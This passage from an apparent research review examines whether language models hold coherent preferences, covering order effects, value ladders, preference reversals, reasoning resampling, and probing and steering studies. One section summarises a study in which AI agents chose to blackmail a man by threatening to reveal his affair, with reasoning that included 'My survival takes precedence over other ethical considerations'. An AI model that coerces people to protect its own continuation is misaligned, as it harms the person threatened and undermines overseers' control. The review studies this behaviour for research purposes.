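The commenter who asked GPT-4o mini to choose between $30 and saving someone from a terminal illness also found that the order of the options mattered. When saving the life was option A and the money was option B, the model had a 68% chance of choosing the money. When the order was reversed, it had a 99.999% chance of choosing to save the life. The model seems to have favoured the letter B in both cases.

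The project's first author could not reproduce the choice of the money and added that sums of money ended up near the bottom of the fitted ranking in this experiment, well below the saved lives. The commenter already knew about the ranking and meant that the model might not understand the question the way the researchers did.

When the commenter asked for a reason, the model wrote that the $30 was "a tangible benefit" and that the other option gave too little context. It showed no sign of realising that the person would die if it took the money. The commenter suggested that the model was comparing the options as two pieces of news, since doctors save people from serious illnesses every day but strangers rarely hand out $30. After the commenter rewrote the options to make explicit that the person would die if the model took the money, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the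 time, whichever option came first.

The author replied that the prompt was meant to compare states of the world implied by a piece of news, not to offer two mutually exclusive options. Stating that the options exclude each other describes different states, so the utilities could reasonably change. This is a fair defence of the fitted numbers as answers to the original question, but it also means that they can't simply be read as the model's willingness to sacrifice one thing for another.

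Mazeika and colleagues argued in an appendix that models use order effects to express indifference. The prompt doesn't allow "neither", so a model with no preference might always answer "A", as a person might. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always took the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and always took the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting held-out choices.

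The car example shows that an order effect in one pair is compatible with orderly preferences elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear if the model had a mild preference and a separate bias towards one letter. Suppose the model's logits favour the car by 1, so that it would choose the car 73% of the time, and the letter A gets a bonus of 3. The model then chooses the car 98% of the time when the car is option A and 12% when it is option B. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, and the model answers "A" at least 88% of the time in either order. A much larger sum of money would overcome the bonus, as it did with GPT-4o.

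Averaging over both orders cancels most of the pull towards a letter whatever its cause, so the improved predictions don't show that the pull expresses indifference. Testing more closely spaced prices would be more informative. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $4,000, it could not be indifferent between the car and all three sums while also preferring more money to less. Either it would have no ranking, not even a tie, between the car and some of those sums, or the pull towards "A" would be hiding its preferences.

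The commenter's figures don't fit indifference either. If a preference and a bias towards B add up in the log-odds, the two percentages imply a preference of about 5.4 for saving the life and a bias of about 6.1 towards B. Without that bias, the model would choose the life 99.5% of the time. Averaging the percentages gives 66% for saving the life. The same two observations can therefore look like a near-certain preference or a moderate one, depending on whether the researcher averages log-odds or choices.

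### Offering "no preference"

The most widely reported result from Mazeika and colleagues concerned the value of human lives. They asked models to compare different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities for each country, where N is the number of people saved. The curves gave an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life for GPT-4o.

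An exchange rate can be large even if the preference behind it is slight. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. With a = 0.1 and a difference of 0.23 in b, the rate is about 10 to 1. Yet a difference of 0.23 on Thurstone's scale, with both standard deviations set to 1, means that the model would choose the favoured country only 56% of the time when the numbers of people are equal. The rate is so high because a model with such a small a barely responds to how many people it saves. (These values are invented, but they show why a reader shouldn't take an exchange rate as a measure of strength.)

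The commenter found that spelling out who would die brought the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much closer to 1. The project's first author said letting models reason before they answered did the same.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, removed the forced choice instead. They used the same 11 countries and asked GPT-4o, at temperature 1, to rate its preference between each pair on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. They ran every pair in both orders, three times. GPT-4o chose the middle option in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a middle option, it again favoured some countries over others.

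These results show that GPT-4o does not always say it values some nationalities more when a researcher asks it to compare them. They also suggest that much of the apparent hierarchy depends on forcing the model to choose, which is consistent with *Mind the Gap*. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to the format of the question.

They don't refute the consistent lean in the forced choices, which their own four-point scale reproduced. A person with no preference between two shirts may still pick the blue one whenever she has to choose. It is also unclear whether "No preference" means that the model values the lives equally. Developers train chat models to avoid ranking nationalities, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. One way to check would be to include "No preference"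 as an option in a choice between the lives of 100 people from one country and 150 from another. A model that values everyone equally should choose the 150. If it still answered "No preference", it would be declining to compare them.

The two studies also calculated their scores differently. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings on a four-point scale, while the other study derived exchange rates from fitted curves. The hierarchy in those average ratings therefore can't confirm or contradict an exchange rate of 10 to 1.

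The rest of their paper finds similar effects of format in five models, all at temperature 0. On 180 survey questions, reversing the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models assessed pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Rating the letters separately gave significantly different results from comparing them directly on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did asking for reasons before the rating. Attempts to make models answer like people from a particular country failed, since people from other countries gave answers closer to the target than the models did.

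Some of these changes alter the question. The models had to play roles such as a hiring manager and a job applicant, who might sensibly want different things from a letter. But reversing the order of the listed answers can't change what anyone values.

### Value ladders

Philosophers have objected that a utility function is easy to find for a fixed set of choices. A better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, if someone prefers a holiday to a bicycle, she should also prefer a better version of that holiday to the bicycle.

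Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. They kept 100 of these seven-step "value ladders" after people and another model, GPT-5.5, checked them. In one example from their slides, a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is the most intense happiness of the person's life.

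When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had models compare every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They ran each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order, and calculated how often the model chose the ladder option. For a coherent model, this win rate should never fall as the ladder option gets better. The paper calls this strict monotonicity, although it allows the win rate to stay the same from one step to the next.

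Only 59.5% of the curves passed on average across 16 model configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and a base model had the lowest, 10.1%. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared human happiness with the alligator, the win rate fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh.

Some of these dips create a preference cycle. If a model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 4, no ranking fits its choices. But a fall from 90% to 80% doesn't create one, because the model still usually chooses both steps over the alligator.

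A smaller dip can still conflict with a mixture of rankings. If every ranking in the mixture puts step 4 above step 3, then step 4 must beat the alligator whenever step 3 does. If the model prefers step 4 to step 3 in 97.3% of cases, the triangle inequality limits the true dip to 2.7 percentage points. The smallest dip the results can show is one trial in 20, or 5 percentage points, so any dip that appears would conflict with a mixture of rankings unless it arose by chance.

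### How easily chance breaks a ladder

With only 20 trials per step, random variation could easily make a coherent model fail. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If these were a model's true probabilities and every trial were independent, the seven observed rates would come out in the right order only about 40% of the time, so the model would fail about 60% of its tests even though its preferences were coherent.

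Models with flatter curves would be much less likely to pass. This table gives the chance that some other coherent models would pass, again with 20 independent trials at each step.

| True win rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 90%, as in the example | 40% |
| 98% at every step | 11% |
| 50% at every step | 0.2% |
| 0% or 100% at every step | 100% |

These figures would be damaging if the researchers had sampled at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the server is almost the only source of variation. The 20 trials then give little more information than two, one for each order, and most win rates should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. Chance therefore can't explain most of the failures. The paper describes a resampling test for this kind of noise, but its results tables don't include it.

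Temperature 0 also turns tiny differences into complete reversals. If step 3 leads the alligator by 0.05 in logits and step 4 trails it by 0.05, their win rates at temperature 1 would be 51% and 49%. At temperature 0, they are 100% and 0%. Ajayi and colleagues note that models choose decisively in individual comparisons, with win rates near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 alone would produce such rates even for options that are almost tied. The test shows that the order of the top answers is often inconsistent, but it can't show whether the inconsistencies are large.

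A small change of wording could be enough to cause a reversal like this. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step is the short original sentence, and the other steps are longer and more elaborate. One of GLM-4.5 Hybrid's dips came at the step from the long description of mild happiness to the short sentence. The checks on the ladders were also less conclusive than the high accuracy suggests. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 candidate ladders passed outright, while 115 were inconclusive and were kept at that stage of the selection.

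Other measures in the paper are more favourable. The best-fitting monotone curve explained about 93% of the variation in win rates on average. On about 95% of the ladders, an option's position also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. Models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but they often put neighbouring steps in the wrong order when comparing them with something else.

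The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 50% at every step and pass all its tests, though it would get only half of the comparisons within a ladder right. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so part of its high score may come from consistently choosing, or rejecting, every step of a ladder. This isn't a fault in the model, since somebody who would always save the alligator rather than give a person ten minutes of happiness, however intense, has coherent preferences.

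Reasoning before the answer helped most of the models that the researchers tested both ways.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model was more coherent with reasoning than the largest was without it, and the middle-sized model was the most coherent of the three both with and without reasoning. This conflicts with the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence increases with scale, although the effect of size is hard to isolate because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones. The gains from reasoning are equally consistent with a model that needs time to apply a stored ranking and one that works out its values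 afresh each time and makes fewer mistakes when it can reason first.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least coherent on topics where their training data contains the most disagreement, such as religion and personal freedom. This is plausible, but the test had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

All these tests ask for a choice or a comparison, but another way to find out what someone values is to ask for a price. In the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, people often chose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet set a higher price on the second bet. For example, someone may choose an 80% chance of $300 over a 20% chance of $1,200 but ask for more money to give up the second bet. Both bets are worth $240 on average, so she could prefer either one, but her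 choice and her prices imply opposite preferences.

In 2026 an independent experimenter tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for the same reversal. The test used 28 pairs of bets like these and eight more pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the experimenter asked the model in separate conversations which bet it preferred and what selling price it would set for each. The experimenter sampled each question ten times for every combination of three prompt formats and two levels of reasoning, which took 25,920 calls across the four models.

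If c is the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and v is the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer bet is higher than one for the riskier bet (counting ties as half), the inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in 80% of samples but prices it higher in only 35%. The rate at which its choices and prices disagree is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. In the main format, this rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. It was low for pairs in which one bet was plainly better, so the models could compare bets well when there was no trade-off.

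Random answers would also produce inconsistency. An indifferent model that split evenly on both questions would give inconsistent answers 50% of the time, even though it had no preference to contradict. The direction of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their overall rate. At the lowest settings, models chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%.

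The difference between these two figures equals the average of c − v, because the terms for random disagreement cancel. Models chose the safer bet about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. The gap was still about 20 points when they reasoned the most. Noise alone would push individual results in both directions and leave an average gap near zero.

Psychologists have attributed the reversal in people to the form of the answer. A price is a sum of money, so people give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose, and less to the chance of winning. Models may weigh the options similarly. They may also have learned the pattern from decades of writing about these experiments, in which case it would be a poor guide to how they value less familiar things.

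### Answers that are stable and still contradict each other

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to separate noise from lasting disagreement in the judgments that models make on a user's behalf. For example, a travel assistant might read a description of a user's tastes and estimate how much she would pay for each flight. These judgments are about the user's preferences, not the model's own, but they raise the same question of whether one set of values lies behind the answers.

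The researchers gave six models short descriptions of users' tastes in flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for one item. Others showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If a user would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for one that costs $380, she gains $100 from the first and $70 from the second. A consistent model's answer to the second kind of question should therefore be that the second flight would have to become $30 cheaper.

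Ford and colleagues split each answer into parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utilities + persistent discrepancy + random error

Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces the random error but leaves the persistent discrepancy unchanged. In one experiment, researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times. They allowed each item to have any value, so a failure to fit could not come from assuming too simple a formula for the user's tastes.

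No model's answers fitted a single set of values in all the tests. Depending on the model, the prices for single items disagreed with the direct comparisons in 41.7% to 87.5% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of cases, the two methods clearly gave opposite preferences.

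Most disagreements were therefore about how much better one item was, and only a few were about which was better. A researcher who just wants a ranking can tolerate many of the first kind, but they are a problem for an assistant that has to decide whether a better room is worth another $80.

Noisy answers can hide contradictions as well as create them. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest detectable disagreements but the largest average error on hotels. Its answers may have varied so much that 15 repeats were too few to show which discrepancies were real. A model with the same underlying contradictions but less variable answers would have failed more tests.

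A model's answers can be stable across samples without being coherent, and stability can even make incoherence easier to see. For example, the researcher's model might choose metaphors over the list in all 20 samples, but when she asks it in separate conversations to rate each task out of 10, it might give metaphors a 6 and the list an 8 every time. None of the three sets of answers varies, but the choice and the ratings imply opposite rankings.

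Such a result has two possible explanations. The model may have one ranking, with each type of question adding its own bias. If ratings of short clerical tasks are always about 3 points too high, she can estimate that bias from many other tasks and subtract it, much as averaging over both orders is meant to remove a preference for a letter. Metaphors would then come out ahead on both measures. Alternatively, each type of question may lead the model to weigh the tasks differently, in which case subtracting a fixed bias would not make the answers agree.

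The evidence so far falls between these extremes. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. In Huang's study, the moral stances that models expressed in their own words closely matched their ratings. Models also rarely contradicted themselves about bets when one was plainly better. Models seem to use much of the same information about what is good or bad to answer different types of question, but they can still give opposite answers when two options are close or when each is better in a different way.

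## How and when the answer is produced

A model can give the same answer repeatedly without having a preference. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may answer 408 in every sample because it calculates the product correctly each time. Recent models may answer questions about risk so consistently for a similar reason. Final answers alone can't confirm this, so researchers also examine the text and internal activity that precede them.

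### Consistent because they calculate

Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked models to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble paid 20 tokens of play money half the time and nothing otherwise. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model faced each of the eleven choices 50 times at temperature 1. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble, which is the point where it switches from choosing the gamble to choosing the sure amount. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model with a certainty equivalent of 7 avoids risk and one with 13 seeks it.

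They measured sampling stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a larger number means less stable answers. They also changed the prompt in ways that should not matter and recorded the largest resulting difference. All the figures are in tokens.

| Model | Standard deviation across repeats | Rephrased prompts | Option order swapped | Offers shown together or separately |
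|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for rephrased prompts exclude the most deviant fifth of the wordings, so the zeros slightly understate how much the answers vary. On Mikaelson and colleagues' own measure, Claude Opus 5 has a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, about ten times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This contradicts their statement that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable than the other models". Still, 0.312 tokens is only about 3% of the gamble's average value, so Opus 5 is far from choosing at random.

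OpenAI's newer full-size models had higher certainty equivalents than its older ones and gave more stable answers. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10 scores about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 is as close to risk-neutral as this test can show. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends arise because newer models may increasingly calculate the gamble's expected value, 0.5 × 20 = 10, and pick the option with the higher number. The calculation gives the same result no matter how often or in what words someone asks, which would explain the stability.

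If they are right, unanimous answers don't show how much better one option is. The gamble is worth only one token more than a sure 9, yet a model that calculates will choose it as reliably as it would over a sure 5. Calculation therefore narrows the spread, much as a low temperature does. But calculation can't be the whole explanation. A sure 10 tokens is worth the same as the gamble, yet a certainty equivalent of 9.5 with almost no spread implies that the model nearly always takes the sure 10. Swapping the options made no difference, so the model must be consistently breaking the tie by something other than their order, perhaps a preference for certainty when all else is equal.

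Two comparisons support the hypothesis. Earlier OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they wrote out their reasoning rather than only giving an answer, and when they saw all eleven offers together rather than separately. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that both conditions make the calculation easier. The reasoning result is more convincing, because seeing the offers together also lets a model keep its answers consistent.

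They also tested short stories in which models tended to avoid risk. In some, the bad outcome crossed a stated threshold with a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent in these stories by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In other stories, the bad outcome was less of something, such as revenue or trips, and nothing in the prompt settled whether to maximise that quantity or be careful. Prompt changes moved the certainty equivalent in these stories by 0.15 to 0.24.

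They tentatively suggest that a model gives stable answers when one rule clearly applies, such as "maximise the average" or "never cross the threshold", and otherwise chooses a rule afresh in each reply. There were only three purpose-built stories of each kind, and some of the changes were not neutral. In a story about agricultural policy, for example, most of the instability came from telling the model that its goal was to maximise something, which is a good reason to answer differently.

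Older models could also calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 replies in which a model passed over the option with the higher expected value. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies and rarely got it wrong, but they gave more weight to other details of the story. In most model families, newer models act on the expected value more often. Among replies that followed it, the share in which the model never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

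Claude Opus 5 is an exception. In one story it managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a sure return of 6% and an even chance of 12% or 2%. It noted that the gamble had the higher average, then chose the sure return because a shortfall would harm retirees who could not make up the loss. This habit of weighing other considerations might also explain why its answers are more spread out on the token gamble, although there is much less to weigh in that question.

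Even the steadiest models don't always choose by expected value alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but for gambles worth $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average value for a certain payout. A model that only compared expected values would be risk-neutral at any stakes.

A model's habit of calculating is a lasting trait, because its weights produce the habit whenever a question has suitable numbers. But the habit is a method of answering, not a ranking of the options. The researcher who asks a model to choose between writing metaphors and alphabetizing a list gives it nothing to calculate, so her question is more like the stories in which no rule clearly applies.

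### How a reply narrows to one answer

The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that drive its choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher can test this by cutting a reply off partway, having the model finish it many times, and counting the final answers. Let pₜ be the probability that a reply will end with "metaphors" given its first t tokens. Before the model writes anything, p₀ is 0.70. By the end of the reply, it is 0 or 1. At every step in between,

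pₜ = Σ P(w) × pₜ₊₁(w)

where the sum runs over every possible next token w. The probability in a single reply can rise or fall with each token, but the average over all the possible continuations stays where it was.

Suppose half of the replies open with "creative" and half with "quick". The model chooses metaphors 95% of the time after "creative" and 45% of the time after "quick", for an average of 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The earlier formula for separating variance within and between wordings also applies to openings. The variance between the two openings is 0.25² = 0.0625, so the first word accounts for about 30% of the total variance and the rest of the reply for the other 70%. Repeating this calculation at each token shows where in the reply the spread in the final answers comes from.

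In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied the replies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in a reply, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each one. Analysing a single reply took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

One question required the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. In continuations from each of the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and the continuations converged on the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. Someone who looked only at the probabilities of the final words would have thought the model had been certain throughout.

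The turning point can be a word or symbol with little meaning of its own. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan for what they will say, whereas language models may decide as they go. A person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change her story to fit the mistake, but a model might.

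Many replies had no such turning point. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, but in none of those to a puzzle about coin flips. Where the test found no change, the model had mostly favoured one answer throughout. In the task closest to a matter of taste, the model had to write a story with one of two given endings, and only 7% of those replies changed abruptly. However, one of the two endings made more sense, so this isn't good evidence that the model had a favourite. GPT-3.5 is also an old model that wrote no hidden reasoning before its answers.

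In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four models that do reason at length. In their main scenario, an AI agent could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. The researchers took 20 replies from each model, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of the reasoning. When they deleted an idea and the model expressed it again later, they deleted it again, until they had replies in which the idea never appeared.

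Some of the sentences expressed striking values, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for an evenly split choice between two options. Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending the man a threatening email, had larger effects, and Macar and colleagues regard these as the points where the model commits. A value that a model states in its reasoning can therefore have almost no influence on its choice.

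Their study of job applications used eight prompts on which the small model Qwen3-8B gave varying answers, offering the candidate an interview 46.3% of the time on average. They generated 500 replies to each prompt and measured how much the chance of a "yes" changed after each kind of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified made a "no" much more likely. Much of the variation in the answers therefore came from which considerations the model happened to mention, as with the selector who thinks about research on some days and teaching on others.

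The candidates' names, which suggested a gender and ethnicity, still affected how often some of these considerations came up. A lasting bias can thus operate through text that varies at random, by making some remarks more likely than others.

A model can also commit to an answer so gradually that no single point of commitment can be found. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They picked out replies that gave this answer without mentioning the professor, then copied longer and longer portions of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that ended in the professor's answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. A genuine preference for metaphors might work in the same way, by influencing many small word choices. The answer would then still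 be undecided halfway through the reply, even though the model had the preference from the start.

Anyone who tries this should let the model write the replacement text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubts about blackmail, the results hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

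### Early and late commitment

A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the model's reasoning and ask for an answer. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this every 30 tokens, drawing five answers each time, and calculates the share that match the answer the model eventually gave. If that share rises as the reasoning continues, it suggests that the model is settling on its answer.

The curve starts above zero, however, because some forced answers match the final one by chance. If the researcher's model would answer "metaphors" 70% of the time when interrupted before it had written anything, the match rate at that point would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Only a rise above that level would be evidence of commitment. An answer can also appear early and then disappear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes available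 answers, which the model gives correctly when interrupted, from stable ones, which remain correct at every later interruption. A question about preferences has no correct answer, so the researcher would check for agreement with the final choice instead.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* tracks the model's probabilities for the two possible verdicts at each token. It counts the model as committed from the first point at which the eventual answer has a probability of at least 88% and stays in the lead until the verdict appears. In one task, the small model Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines and then say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It committed 17 tokens before the verdict on average, and the verdict came at about the 43rd token. When it had to say which of two sums was larger, it committed 31 tokens before the verdict, only five or six tokens into the reply. Tracking the probabilities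 can show when the model committed, whereas letting it continue from different points in a reply could not, because these replies always used the highest-scoring token and would have ended the same way each time.

How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity during reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, the answer developed during the reasoning. Stopping the models once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

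*Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model that could either act or abstain decided very late in its reasoning. It measured how well a probe predicted the decision using the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of one decision than to a randomly chosen case of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the prompt text alone. At the end of the reasoning, it jumped to 0.976. Part of that jump may be trivial, because the model may have written down its decision by then, and the probe could simply be detecting that text.

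If a model had a stored favourite between metaphors and lists, it would probably commit to an answer early, as it does when it recalls a fact. But an early commitment is not enough to show a preference, because a habit of choosing whichever option is listed first would also settle the answer before the reasoning began.

### Secrets that exist only in the text

Another approach is to ask whether a model can settle on something without writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions, in which the model is supposed to think of an object and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. That could not happen if the model had picked an object at the start.

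*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "jazz" and "bath", and the player guesses Z. The correct response depends on which word is the secret. But the model works only from the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its probabilities for each response are the same too, and it can't be right in both. Reasoning models may choose a word in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat services discard that reasoning between turns.

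To test this, Baldelli and colleagues played 50 games with each of four models and copied the conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether it was one of several words that fitted the clues, including the word the model had revealed in the first copy. The models confirmed that word and rejected all the others in only 2% to 12% of games. When the models could keep their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, they did so in 82% to 98% of games.

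Shkolnikov found the same contrast in a simpler game. When the secret choice, number 8, was written in the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% probability when asked later. Earlier work had suggested that models' secret choices drift during a conversation, but the drift almost vanished once the choice was in the text. Models can evidently keep to a choice only if it is written somewhere they can read it.

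The proof does not apply to a model whose weights lead it to treat "jazz" as the secret in every game, because that model could answer consistently without ever writing the word down. A lasting preference would work like this, since it would be the same in every conversation and the model would not need to remember it. A model that fails these tests didn't make a private choice in that game, but it may still have lasting favourites.

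In the number-guessing experiment by Huang and colleagues, one version of GPT-4o's rates of "yes" for the numbers from 1 to 10 added up to 1.085, close to the total of 1 expected from a model with a single secret number. But the total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and almost zero when it was 1 to 40, so the match was a coincidence. The model did have a strong leaning towards 7, answering "yes" to it in 60.5% of trials at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.1, this rose to 89.5% and the total was 0.985. This made it look almost as if the model had secretly chosen 7, but the low temperature had only magnified a leaning in its weights.

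Long games are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than various other things. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to only 21% when they told it the object at every step, so most of the contradictions must have had other causes, such as mistakes in comparing the objects.

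### Predicting a choice before the first word

Some choices can be predicted from a model's internal activity before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that could sometimes predict, before the first token of reasoning, whether a model would call an outside tool. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for final answers, with AUROC values above 0.9 on most tasks.

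Since all runs of the same prompt are identical until the first token, a probe at that point must make the same prediction for all 20 of the researcher's samples. The best it can do is predict "metaphors" every time, which will be right in 70% of samples on average. Over many different prompts,

highest possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of giving one of two answers to each prompt. If a probe is right 95% of the time, the leading answer must have an average probability of at least 95%. High accuracy before the first token thus means that the prompts had mostly settled the answers already, as the researcher could also have found by sampling.

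Unlike sampling, a probe can identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that the researcher can then change. Changing the pattern is called steering, and usually means adding a multiple of a direction (a fixed pattern of activity) while the model runs. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered along the direction their probe had found, between 7% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. This suggests that the activity before the reasoning can influence both the decision and the reasons the model gives for it.

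Strong steering can also disrupt a model, so experimenters compare it with equally strong steering in an unrelated direction. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steering along the probe's direction flipped many more answers than steering along unrelated directions. But the paper leaves open whether the steering changed a commitment the model had already made or some other feature that later affected its reasoning.

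A failure to steer is hard to interpret as well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the direction a probe uses with the difference between the model's average activity in two groups of examples, such as true and false statements. The cosine between the two, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was only 0.25 to 0.46. The paper estimates the effect of steering as

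relative effect ≈ relative strength of the push × cosine

A probe's direction could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference in averages before it caused the same amount of side effects. Its effect should therefore be roughly one to two thirds as large. The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it, so weak steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept.

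### Does the direction represent a preference?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, examined how Qwen3-4B chooses between short-term and long-term options. Their best probe identified the preferred option with 99.2% accuracy. The model's activity for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the end of the user's message, but had separated by the end of the few tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the choice could be read just before the model began to answer.

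Steering also worked, and its effect was strongest a few layers before the one where the probe was most accurate. It multiplied the odds that the model chose the long-term option by about 3.4, enough to turn a 50/50 split into 77/23. Without a deadline, the model's preference was also stable when the experimenters swapped the order of the options.

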